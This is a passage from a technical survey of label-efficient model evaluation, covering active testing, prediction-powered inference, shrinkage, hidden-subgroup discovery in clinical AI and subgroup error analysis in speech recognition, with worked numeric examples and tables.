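vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [ 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 ].

N is the number of items, M is the number labelled, and qₘ is the probability, at step m, of picking the item that was picked. The loss could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. At step m there are N − m + 1 items left. If all of them are equally likely to be picked, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item with twice that probability gets a weight of about one half, as long as M is much smaller than N.

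In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the simpler datasets and about half as many for the hardest. When a network trained on only 250 images also served as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling. The network gave high confidence to many of its wrong predictions, so the program rarely picked those images. A different type of model worked better as the surrogate because it made different mistakes. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum chance of each item being picked, which limits how large the weights can become.

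Without a minimum selection probability, one recording can dominate the estimated failure rate. If a recording with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled turned out to be a failure, it would count as 10,000 failures. In a pool of 100,000 recordings, that would add ten percentage points to the estimate.

Later work has adapted active testing to large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose items and adds a running estimate of how well the method is working. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weighting performed no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. The surrogate was often sure of answers that the tested model got wrong, and those items received very large weights.

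They went back to strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. Questions on which the ten answers disagree more go into higher strata, of which there are five. The number of labels from each stratum is

n_h ∝ N_h × ( √(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75 ),

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the added 0.75 keeps the sampling rates fairly even. No stratum can have more than five-thirds the rate of another, which prevents extreme weights.

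Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. This reduction was much smaller than in the image tests, but it didn't depend on an exceptionally good surrogate. On one benchmark, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. These comparisons are somewhat noisy, since with 100 labels the method's approximate rule did better than Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, which should be the best possible.

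Liu and colleagues tested only questions with answers that software could check. An operator could try the same approach on speech by running a small recogniser several times, or several recognisers once, and grouping recordings into strata by how much the transcripts differ. Recordings that every run gets wrong in the same way would fall in the stratum with the least disagreement, so the operator also needs to transcribe a reasonable number of recordings from that stratum.

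### Searching for the worst group

Sometimes the operator only wants to know which group has the highest failure rate. For this case, *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) directs labels towards the groups that could plausibly be the worst.

The method keeps a probability distribution for each group's accuracy. It starts from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and after r correct answers in n trials the distribution becomes

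Beta(α + r, β + n − r).

The average of this distribution is (α + r)/(α + β + n), and it becomes narrower as labels accumulate. A technique called Thompson sampling then chooses where to look next:

1. Draw one random accuracy from each group's distribution.
2. Pick the group with the lowest draw, and label a random item from it.
3. Update that group's distribution and repeat.

Suppose α and β are both 1, and the operator has 20 transcripts each from groups B and C. Eighteen of B's transcripts and 16 of C's are usable. The accuracy distributions have means of 86% for B and 77% for C, but they overlap, so B has the lower draw about one time in five. The operator therefore mostly transcribes recordings from group C but keeps checking B.

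Ji and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, with the model's predicted categories as the groups. The table gives the share of the test set that they had to label to identify the least accurate category reliably:

| Data | Categories | Random sampling | Active Bayesian Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 96.9% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 81.1% | 24.9% |
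| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 53.9% | 16.9% |
| DBpedia text | 14 | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| House numbers | 10 | 90.5% | 82.8% |

Label savings were largest with many categories, because random sampling then uses most labels on categories that are clearly not the worst. With 10 or 14 categories, savings were small or absent, so an operator with three groups would probably save little, while one with 50 voice clusters, like Amazon's, could save more.

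Active selection helped far less with estimating every category's accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the starting distributions, which Ji and colleagues centred on the model's average confidence in each category and gave the weight of two labels. With two labels per category on ImageNet, these distributions reduced the typical error from 29.4 to 13.2 points, and active selection didn't reduce it further. If the model is overconfident about a group, that group's starting distribution is centred too high, but a few dozen real labels outweigh it. Active selection reduced the number of labels needed by 5% to 35% when the goal was to decide which of two categories was more accurate, or whether they were within five points of each other.

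The method also assumes the operator can pick an item from a particular group. This is easy when the groups are predicted categories, which the model supplies, but picking by accent requires group labels or a classifier.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Finding failures and estimating their rate require different samples. In a simple random sample, about one transcript in 250 would be a failure from group C. Among utterances that the accent classifier flagged, about one in 20 would be. An engineer who wants examples to study the day after an update should start with the flagged utterances.

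The operator can also search by confidence. Suppose the 10,000 utterances with the lowest confidence have a failure rate of 30% and the other 90,000 a rate of 3%, which again makes 5.7% overall:

| Low-confidence transcripts | Other transcripts | Failures found | Unweighted failure rate | Margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 57 | 5.7% | 1.3 points |
| 230 | 770 | 92 | 9.2% | 1.2 points |
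| 500 | 500 | 165 | 16.5% | 1.4 points |
| 900 | 100 | 273 | 27.3% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 30.0% | no estimate |

Up to a point, a sample can find more failures without losing precision. The Neyman allocation in the second row finds more failures than the first row and has the smallest margin. Even the third row finds almost three times as many failures as a random sample with about the same margin. Beyond that, finding more failures makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. In the last row, no weighting can recover the overall rate, because 90,000 utterances had no chance of selection.

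Active Bayesian Assessment creates a subtler bias. If a group happens to have few failures in its first few transcripts, it receives few more, and its estimated failure rate stays too low. A group that happens to have many early failures receives more transcripts, which correct the estimate. Estimated failure rates therefore tend to be too low across groups. The group ranked worst may still look worse than it is, because chance failures make a group more likely to be ranked worst. After the search, the operator should measure that group's failure rate on a fresh random sample.

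The operator can simply divide the budget. If it uses 800 transcripts for equal random samples from the three groups, the margin for group C rises only from 4.3 to 4.8 points. It can use the other 200 for recordings where failures seem most likely and keep them out of the monthly figures. The random samples also suit the way companies usually buy transcription. Fogliato and colleagues studied one-off selection because clients typically send annotators a whole batch at once, whereas Thompson sampling works best when each label arrives before the next choice.

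Keeping the two parts separate also makes results comparable from month to month. If an engineer improves the screening in March, the share of failures among the 200 will rise even though the recogniser has not changed.

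## Combining a few labels with many proxy scores

A random sample of 100 transcripts gives an unbiased estimate of a group's failure rate, but if a fifth of them are unusable, the margin of error is about eight points. Proxy scores, such as an estimated word error rate (WER) for each recording, cover all of the group's traffic but may be far too optimistic. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labelled recordings to correct the proxy:

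PPI estimate = average proxy over all items + average of (label − proxy) over labelled items.

The label is 1 for an unusable transcript and 0 for a usable one, and the proxy is a predicted chance of failure. Suppose the proxy averages 12% over a whole group. On 100 recordings chosen at random from the group and transcribed by people, the proxy averages 11%, but 19% of the model's transcripts are unusable. The proxy is eight points too low on these recordings, so PPI adds eight points to the 12% and estimates that 20% of the whole group's transcripts are unusable.

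The estimate is one point higher than the labels alone would give, because the labelled recordings looked slightly easier than the group's recordings as a whole. PPI is equivalent to the difference estimator, a classical method in survey sampling, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*.

### Ignoring a useless proxy

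PPI removes a proxy's bias, but if the proxy is unrelated to which transcripts fail, subtracting it from the labels only adds noise. In the example, an unrelated proxy with a standard deviation of 20 points would increase the margin from 7.8 to 8.8 points.

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the proxy by a weight λ:

tuned estimate = average label + λ × (average proxy over all items − average proxy over labelled items).

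In the example, a weight of 1 gives 19 + (12 − 11) = 20%, as before, and a weight of 0 gives 19%, the result from labels alone. When unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones, the best weight is the covariance of the label and the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Software estimates this weight from the labelled items, and the estimate is near zero if the proxy is uncorrelated with the label.

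The best weight can also be above 1. In the earlier example of five utterances, the WER estimator ranked them perfectly, but its estimates rose by only three points for every ten-point rise in the true WER. Ordinary PPI would reduce the standard error by 30%, while a weight of 10/3 would remove it.

A proxy may work well for some groups and badly for others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) therefore weights the proxy separately in each stratum. Kawano and colleagues fit one weight for all groups, which is steadier when each group has few labels. But if the proxy fails for only one small group, the shared weight hardly changes, and that group's estimate becomes noisier than it would be without the proxy.

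### Borrowing from other groups

With either kind of weight, a group's estimate still depends mainly on its own few labels. Small area estimation also uses what the other groups have in common. Statisticians developed it for surveys with a large overall sample but few respondents in some districts.

The standard method, the Fay–Herriot model, first predicts each group's rate from a pattern across all groups. For example, it might fit a line relating groups' failure rates to their average proxy scores. It then pulls, or shrinks, each group's own estimate towards its prediction:

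shrunk estimate = γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate,

γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates around their predictions, and d is the squared standard error of the group's own estimate. A less precise estimate moves further toward the prediction.

Suppose a group's own estimate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 points, and the model predicts 10%. If σ is 3 points, γ is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the shrunk estimate is 0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 10 = 13.6%. More labels would move it back towards 20%:

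| Labels from the group | Standard error | Shrunk estimate | Model's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 13.6% | 8.9% to 18.3% |
| 400 | 2 points | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.2% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 19.0% | 17.1% to 20.9% |

If the groups' true rates stay that close to their predictions, 20% is probably an unlucky sample and 13.6% is the better guess. But an operator looking for failures needs to find the groups whose true rates are far from their predictions. If this group's true rate is 20%, the interval from 100 labels excludes it. An operator that investigates any group above 15% would also not investigate this one, because its estimate is 13.6%.

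Shrinkage can bring back the bias that PPI removed. If the recogniser is overconfident on a group, the group's average proxy score is too low, and so is any prediction based on it. Operators should therefore base alarms on each group's own estimate and keep the shrunk estimates for comparing many groups in routine reports.

### A benchmark and a set of chatbot ratings

Kawano and colleagues combine the two ideas by shrinking tuned PPI estimates. They tested this by estimating how often Microsoft's phi-4 language model correctly answered each of 34 types of benchmark question. They used phi-4's results on only 10% of the 9,324 questions, about 27 per type.

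They tried three proxies for whether phi-4 would get a question right: whether a small mathematics model had, whether a small general model had, and what share of earlier models had. These correlated with phi-4's results at 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points:

| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Share of earlier models |
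|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned PPI with shrinkage | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, borrowing most from related types | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Ordinary PPI did worse than labels alone with both weak proxies. Tuning reduced the proxies' weight to about a third, and PPI then no longer did worse. Most of the remaining improvement came from using each question type's average proxy score to predict phi-4's accuracy on it. Shrinking the estimates towards a single overall average, without any proxy, reduced the error only to 8.0 points.

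The two weak proxies predicted individual answers about equally well, but the general model's averages better predicted phi-4's accuracy by type. A proxy's accuracy on single items therefore doesn't show how well it will predict a group's average.

Labels were still worth more than any of these methods. With twice as many labels and no proxy, the error was 5.6 points.

The second test used what the paper calls agent traffic, drawn from PRISM, a research dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated the dataset as the traffic of one service and estimated average satisfaction for 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type. For the proxy scores, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 nano predict every rating, which cost about six dollars.

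With 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group, the typical error was 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. Tuned PPI reduced it to 2.4 and shrinkage to 2.3. The error fell to 1.5 with three added facts about each response: its length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the participant had chosen it over the alternatives. That last fact probably explains much of the improvement, since participants rated chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, but few operators receive such clear feedback on every output.

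Neither test measured performance for groups of people. In both tests, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but that figure is an average over groups. If the intervals never contained the true value for a group with 2% of the traffic, but did so 95% of the time for every other group, average coverage weighted by traffic would still be 93.1%.

In a small pilot, all of a group's labels may agree. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the group's estimate would not be shrunk at all. Kawano and colleagues left such question types out of the calculation for that sample. Such cases were rare in the benchmark but would be more common among groups with low failure rates.

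The version that borrowed most from related groups was best on the benchmark but not on PRISM, so an operator needs a way to choose a method without knowing the true rates. Kawano and colleagues split the labels into five parts, fitted each method to four of them and compared its estimates with the fifth. The fifth part is itself a small, noisy sample, so the raw comparison made the chosen method's error look four times as large as it was. Correcting for that noise reduced the reported error to 1.07 times the true error. The score averages over groups, so the method with the best score may still do badly for a small group.

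### Labels from flagged cases

PPI and the methods that build on it require a sample in which every item had a known chance of selection. In many services, however, people review a conversation because a user complained or because software flagged it.

Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM. Responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample as chosen ones, but the researchers calculated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The estimates were biased, and collecting more labels did not reduce the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

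PPI does not fix this. GPT-5 nano scored rejected responses only about 5 points lower than chosen ones, while participants rated them about 28 points lower. If the labeled sample contains too many rejected responses, PPI therefore overestimates how far the proxy's scores exceed participants' ratings on average, and subtracts too much.

The same thing could happen to a voice assistant. Suppose users repeat 20% of a group's requests, and the assistant failed on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The true failure rate is then 20%. If reviewers are twice as likely to pick a repeated request, repeats make up a third of the sample and the measured failure rate is 26.7%. The margin of error with 100 labels is 8.7 points, so the interval still includes the true rate. With 10,000 labels it shrinks to 0.9 points, so the interval excludes the true rate and the operator would be confident in the wrong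 figure.

An operator that set the sampling rates can correct the estimate by giving each repeated request half the weight. If reviewers picked whatever caught their attention, the right weights are unknown and can't be worked out from the labels. It is safer to label a random sample and use the flags as a proxy.

### Filling in the missing labels

For classifiers that answer yes or no, some methods estimate how likely each unlabelled item is to be positive, then calculate a group's performance from those probabilities. Measuring gaps between groups with labels alone can take tens of thousands of labels. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example in which a model finds 95% of positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of the cases in each group are positive. An auditor would need at least 96,000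 labels to have a 95% chance of measuring the gap to within one percentage point.

The three researchers, who also worked on Active Bayesian Assessment, use the labels to recalibrate the model's scores separately for each group. If s is the model's score for "yes", the recalibrated probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s))).

When a and b are 1 and c is 0, the score stays the same. Each group has its own values of a, b and c, but the method treats them as draws from a distribution shared by all groups, so the estimates for a group with few labels also use data from the other groups. The method then averages the recalibrated probabilities that the answers are correct over the unlabelled items and combines this average with the labelled results.

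On Adult, a standard census dataset, estimating a neural network's accuracy gap between racial groups from ten labels alone gave an average error of 16.5 percentage points. Bayesian calibration reduced the error to 3.9 points. Ten labels alone are a weak baseline, though, because always estimating a gap of zero would also have beaten them if the true gap was under 16.5 points.

The method depends on the three-parameter curve having roughly the right shape for each group. Ji and colleagues found that the method's intervals became overconfident as labels accumulated, probably because the shape was wrong. Gao and Gronsbell (2026) show how serious this problem can be in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. They simulated a model whose scores were less informative for some groups than others. With 400 labels, the 95% intervals from Bayesian calibration contained the true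 gap about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, that fell to less than 40%, because the intervals had narrowed around a wrong value. The method also substantially underestimated the gap.

Gao and Gronsbell's own method, Infairness, predicts the missing labels by fitting a more flexible regression in each group. The regression can use information besides the model's score, such as a patient's age or insurance. It always includes the score and the model's yes-or-no answer, so its errors average about zero among the items marked "yes" and among those marked "no". As a result, the group's estimated performance approaches the true value as labels accumulate, even if the regression has the wrong form.

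One study used Infairness to audit a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using labels alone, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, so it would need at least 43.5% fewer labels for the same precision. No method found a significant gap.

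Infairness assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample and that each group has enough of them. When the smallest group in a simulation had about 40 labels, the intervals from Infairness and the other methods contained the true value too rarely.

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use several classifiers at once in a method called SSME (Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation):

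1. Guess a label for each unlabelled item from the classifiers' average score.
2. Estimate how the classifiers' scores are distributed among positive items and among negative ones.
3. Use those distributions to recalculate each unlabelled item's probability of being positive.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, always keeping the known labels fixed.

SSME was tested on hospital records from Boston, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients. Averaged over groups and four performance measures, its error was 2.6 times lower than with labels alone for groups defined by race, 2.4 times lower for age groups and 5.3 times lower for sex. Bayesian calibration came close for race, at about 2.4 times lower. In the paper's main tests, SSME's advantage over labels alone shrank from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 1.6-fold with 100.

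SSME assumes that labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. For subgroups, Shanmugam and colleagues appear to fit one model to all patients and apply it to each group, which also assumes that a given set of scores means the same thing in every group. This second assumption could hardly be checked with 20 labels, because a group with 2% of patients would have less than one label on average. If all the classifiers were overconfident about that group, SSME would probably overestimate their accuracy on it.

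### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

An operator can also use proxy scores before labelling, to divide recordings into strata. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much correction adds after this stratification. They used collections in which people had already judged every item, mostly by saying which of two chatbot answers they preferred, and revealed only a quarter of the judgements to each method.

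Their baseline sorts items into ten bins by automatic score, labels the same share of each bin and averages the human judgements. Without the bins, squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data. They then added a tuned correction like PPI++, with a separate weight for each bin:

| Score bins in each group of items | Effect of the correction on squared error |
|---|---|
| One | 5% to 38% lower |
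| Five | 0% to 2% higher |
| Ten | 3% to 9% higher |

When bins are narrow, the labelled and unlabelled items in each bin have almost the same average score, so there is little left to correct. Each bin also has few labels for learning a weight. Even if the best fixed weights had been known in advance, correction after ten-bin sampling would have reduced squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten score bins, or fewer when labels are scarce. Correction is more useful when the labels already exist, because it is too late to use a new proxy to decide which examples to label. Liu and colleagues did not test shrinkage across groups, which produced most of the improvement in Kawano and colleagues' benchmark.

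More accurate averages also don't guarantee better decisions. Liu and colleagues tried a rule that took more labels from bins where the scores suggested that human judgements would vary. It reduced squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems but identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. An operator searching for the worst-served group should use past data with known answers to check how often a method finds that group.

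### Applying this to speech recognition

None of these studies used speech, and there appear to be no published tests of PPI or small area estimation on speech recognition errors. The WER estimators that Park and colleagues built could supply the proxy. If r is the correlation between proxy and label, tuned PPI needs about 1 − r² times as many labels as a simple average. The correlations they found for an estimator trained on Whisper's mistakes would give these savings:

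| Transcripts | Correlation | Labels needed, compared with no proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's, of TED talks | 0.88 | 23% |
| An older recogniser's | 0.54 | 71% |
| Five recognisers', of newspaper text read aloud | 0.26 | 93% |

For a dialect, the saving would depend on the correlation within that dialect's recordings.

An operator would also have to adapt the method to WER, because the number of reference words in untranscribed recordings is unknown. The operator could use PPI to separately estimate the average number of errors and the average number of reference words per recording, then divide the first estimate by the second. The operator should again calculate the standard error from differences between speakers, since a standard error that is too small would also make the shrinkage too weak.

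Missing group labels complicate the calculation further, since PPI averages the proxy over all of a group's recordings. If an accent classifier selects those recordings, its mistakes distort the average. To avoid this, the operator can draw a random sample from all traffic and have transcribers note which speakers belong to the group. The operator can then estimate the share of all recordings that come from the group and the share that both come from the group and failed, using the classifier's probabilities as part of the proxy. Dividing the second share by the first gives the group's failure rate. This works even if the classifier is biased, but a small group would still supply very few of the transcripts.

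## Clinical models: searching for failing subgroups that nobody has named

Prediction-powered inference and shrinkage help only with groups that are already defined. Medical researchers have also searched for groups on which a model fails but which patient records don't identify. Most of their methods need some labels, which in medicine often arrive late. A hospital may not learn for weeks whether a discharged patient was readmitted. Software can sometimes propose groups without labels, but nobody can measure a model's accuracy on them until labels arrive.

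### Slice discovery

A slice is a set of inputs that share a characteristic. Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model does badly, usually by grouping inputs that look alike and produce similar errors. One such method, Domino, uses a separate network's numerical representation of each input, the model's prediction and the correct label.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, left out the label so that the method could group images from a deployed system. They tested it on a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays:

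1. Run each image through CLIP, a general-purpose image network, and compress the resulting list of numbers.
2. Record the probabilities that the tested model gives.
3. Fit 15 groups, each with a typical appearance and a typical prediction.
4. Assign new images to these groups, then use labels to calculate the accuracy in each.

In step 3, the software chooses the groups that give the images the highest total score, where the score of image i is

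log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(zᵢ | group j) × P(ŷᵢ | group j)^γ.

Here zᵢ is the image's representation and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. A larger γ gives the prediction more influence on the grouping.

Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real data, so Bissoto and colleagues first created some. They added a hospital tag to the corner of some X-rays and bright vertical lines to some. In the most extreme version, the tag and the lines each appeared in 80% of training images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the rest. A model can learn to treat such marks as signs of disease. The marks were equally common in test images with and without disease, so relying on them caused errors.

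The researchers then treated the lines as the only recorded mark. Comparing images with and without lines revealed an accuracy gap but missed the much larger gaps that involved the tag. The simplified Domino, given no information on either mark, found groups with about the right accuracies. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the marks were conspicuous and closely tied to the errors.

### Hidden groups in real X-rays

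On unaltered X-rays, most discovered groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but some were below 60%. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, examined such groups more closely, using 22,281 test images. In this table, sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, and specificity is the share of other images that it correctly cleared:

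| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% | 48% | 94% |
| Women | 87% | 46% | 93% |
| Aged 60 or under | 91% | 51% | 95% |
| Over 60 | 84% | 45% | 92% |
| A0: more men and high body weight | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| A6: no clear explanation | 88% | 22% | 96% |
| A10: more pacemakers and positive predictions | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| A5: positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% |

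Accuracy differed by one point between the sexes and seven between the age groups, but ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups.

Group A5 is weaker evidence of a failing subgroup than it seems, because the method uses the model's predictions to form groups. The model called nearly every image in A5 positive, and about 61% of them did show an enlarged heart, so the group's accuracy is roughly the share of positive predictions that were right. Similarly, a group made up mostly of negative predictions will have low sensitivity, which may explain some of the low sensitivity in A0 and A6. An operator can check this by setting γ to zero, which groups images by appearance alone.

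The same effect probably explains a result from the 2025 study, in which a skin cancer model was only 5% accurate on a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The model must therefore have misclassified at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant.

To describe the groups, Bissoto and colleagues compared each one with all other images on every recorded attribute and kept the differences that were significant and reasonably large. The groups were most strongly linked to how the hospital took the image, such as from the front or the side. Sex had a mild influence on five groups. Many patients in A10 had pacemakers. Retraining the model with more weight on A10 raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

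Some differences in accuracy between groups remained unexplained. A1 and A13, for example, had similar profiles but differed by six points. A hospital could still send a specialist the images from a group where the model performs poorly, without knowing what those images have in common.

The groups also depend on the network that supplies the representation. With CLIP, none of the groups was linked to lung disease, but with a version trained on medical images, four were. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a failure caused by a slight difference in how a machine took the image may leave little trace in the representation. CLIP easily separated front views from side views, but images from two scanners may differ much less.

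### Estimating missing attributes

Sometimes the relevant attributes are obvious, but the hospital didn't record them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from the image with a tool called CAPRA. CAPRA gives a probability for each age bracket, sex or level of image quality, calibrated on a small set of images with recorded attributes. It then gives most weight to attributes that it can estimate reliably and that are associated with large differences in performance.

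CAPRA can't find a group defined by an attribute nobody listed, so it has more in common with an accent classifier than with Domino. The main comparison used CAPRA's groups to improve model training. Across five training methods and three kinds of medical image, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 combinations, while balanced accuracy fell in four.

### Two hundred tests

Any search through many subgroups will find some that look bad by luck. An operator who tests 200 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms even if no subgroup is actually failing.

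The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 groups, a p-value must be below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. This also lowers sensitivity, so under the sample-size rule from the earlier sections, each group would need about 2.6 times as many labels to detect the same gap. Bissoto and colleagues used this correction and still found that accuracy differed significantly from the rest in 11 of their 15 groups. However, their test treats images as independent, although one patient can have several X-rays.

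The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05/200, and finds the last one that is within its limit. It then flags that group and every group above it in the list. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented search:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
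|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00050 | No | Flag |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.00075 | No | Flag |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00100 | No | Flag |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.00125 | No | No |

The third group is over its own limit, but the procedure flags it because the fourth is within its limit.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines this procedure with a test that does not assume a particular distribution for the data. The operator sets a tolerance, such as a gap of one percentage point. The test calculates how unevenly the operator would have to weight a group's labelled cases to bring its gap down to that tolerance. More uneven weights give a smaller p-value.

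A test of the method used COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants rated high risk, the method flagged Black men under 25 because they reoffended more often than white defendants did. The high-risk rating was therefore right more often for these young men, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean a model is less accurate for the flagged group.

In simulations with two groups, false flags stayed well below the 5% limit. Tang and colleagues' proof assumes that no case belongs to more than one group, but searches often produce overlapping groups, such as "women" and "women under 25".

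A correction controls false alarms but does not fix exaggerated gaps. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in all 200 groups, and the operator has 100 labels from each. The worst-looking group will have a measured failure rate of about 19% by luck alone. With 100 new labels, its measured rate would probably return to around 10%.

Held-out confirmation guards against this. The operator searches one half of the labelled data, picks a few suspicious groups, and tests them on the other half. With three groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, instead of 0.00025. But the search has only half the data, so it may miss small groups.

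### SHIFT: finding a loss and its cause

Singh and colleagues build held-out confirmation into SHIFT, a method for finding subgroups that have lost accuracy between two periods or places. It needs outcomes from both. Their split of a rise in error into a part from changed inputs and a part from changed outcomes provides the first two tests. For changed outcomes, SHIFT works like this:

1. **Set limits.** The operator chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and the largest acceptable loss, τ.
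2. **Find a candidate.** On half the data, software learns to predict the old error rate Z₀(x) and the new one Z₁(x) for each kind of case. The candidate subgroup consists of all cases where Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) is greater than τ.
3. **Confirm it.** On the other half, SHIFT tests whether the average of Z₁ − Z₀ − τ in the candidate subgroup is above zero.
4. **Look for the cause.** If it is, SHIFT tests whether a change involving only one variable, or one set of variables, could account for the loss.

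For changed inputs, step 2 instead searches for a subgroup that now contains more of the cases on which the model already did badly.

In step 4, SHIFT lists a variable as a possible cause when the test fails to rule it out. With little data, the test can rule out few variables, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small.

Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a model that predicts hospital readmissions. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 points. SHIFT found a subgroup, 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The number of emergency department visits was the most likely cause, through both changed inputs and changed outcomes. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference,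 changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

In the second case, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT flagged demographic variables. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables raised its AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining it on everyone raised the AUC to 73.0%, and the intervals for the two updates overlap. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

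Both subgroups were very large, so these results don't show that SHIFT can find a subgroup that makes up 2% of users. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful change in outcomes only 56% of the time, though two older tests detected it just 26% and 6% of the time.

### Combinations of metadata in speech

After slice discovery, the operator still has to work out what a group's members have in common. A metadata search avoids this step because it covers only groups defined by their metadata, such as "women who speak fast". *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues) uses speakers' age and gender, recording conditions, and properties that software can compute, such as speaking rate and duration.

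Ten attributes with three values each can form over a million subgroups, so the search uses a minimum size, such as 0.1% of the data. If "women who speak fast" is too small a group, so is every narrower group within it, and the software can skip them all.

The software calculates the difference between each remaining group's word error rate (WER) and the overall WER. On LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings, a small version of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 6.06% overall and 17.03% on short recordings of women speaking fast. A larger version had a WER of 11.31% on that group.

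Koudounas and colleagues use Shapley values to find out which attribute contributes most to a subgroup's performance gap. An attribute's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the gap, averaged over every order in which the attributes could be added. Suppose fast speech alone adds 4 points to WER, short recordings alone add 5, and the two together add 12. Fast speech adds 4 points if it comes first and 7 (12 minus 5) if it comes second, so its share is 5.5 points. Short recordings account for the other 6.5.

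They test each difference with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages. The test treats recordings as independent, although a small group in LibriSpeech may contain only a few speakers.

A large search can also turn up differences that are due to chance. Koudounas and Giobergia (2024), in *Houston we have a Divergence*, searched recordings from NASA's Apollo missions. One version of Whisper had a WER of 80.0% overall and 83.0% for its worst group, with a t-value of 2.41. Among 200 groups with no real differences, about three would have a t-value at least that far from zero, so the worst group of many could easily be one of them.

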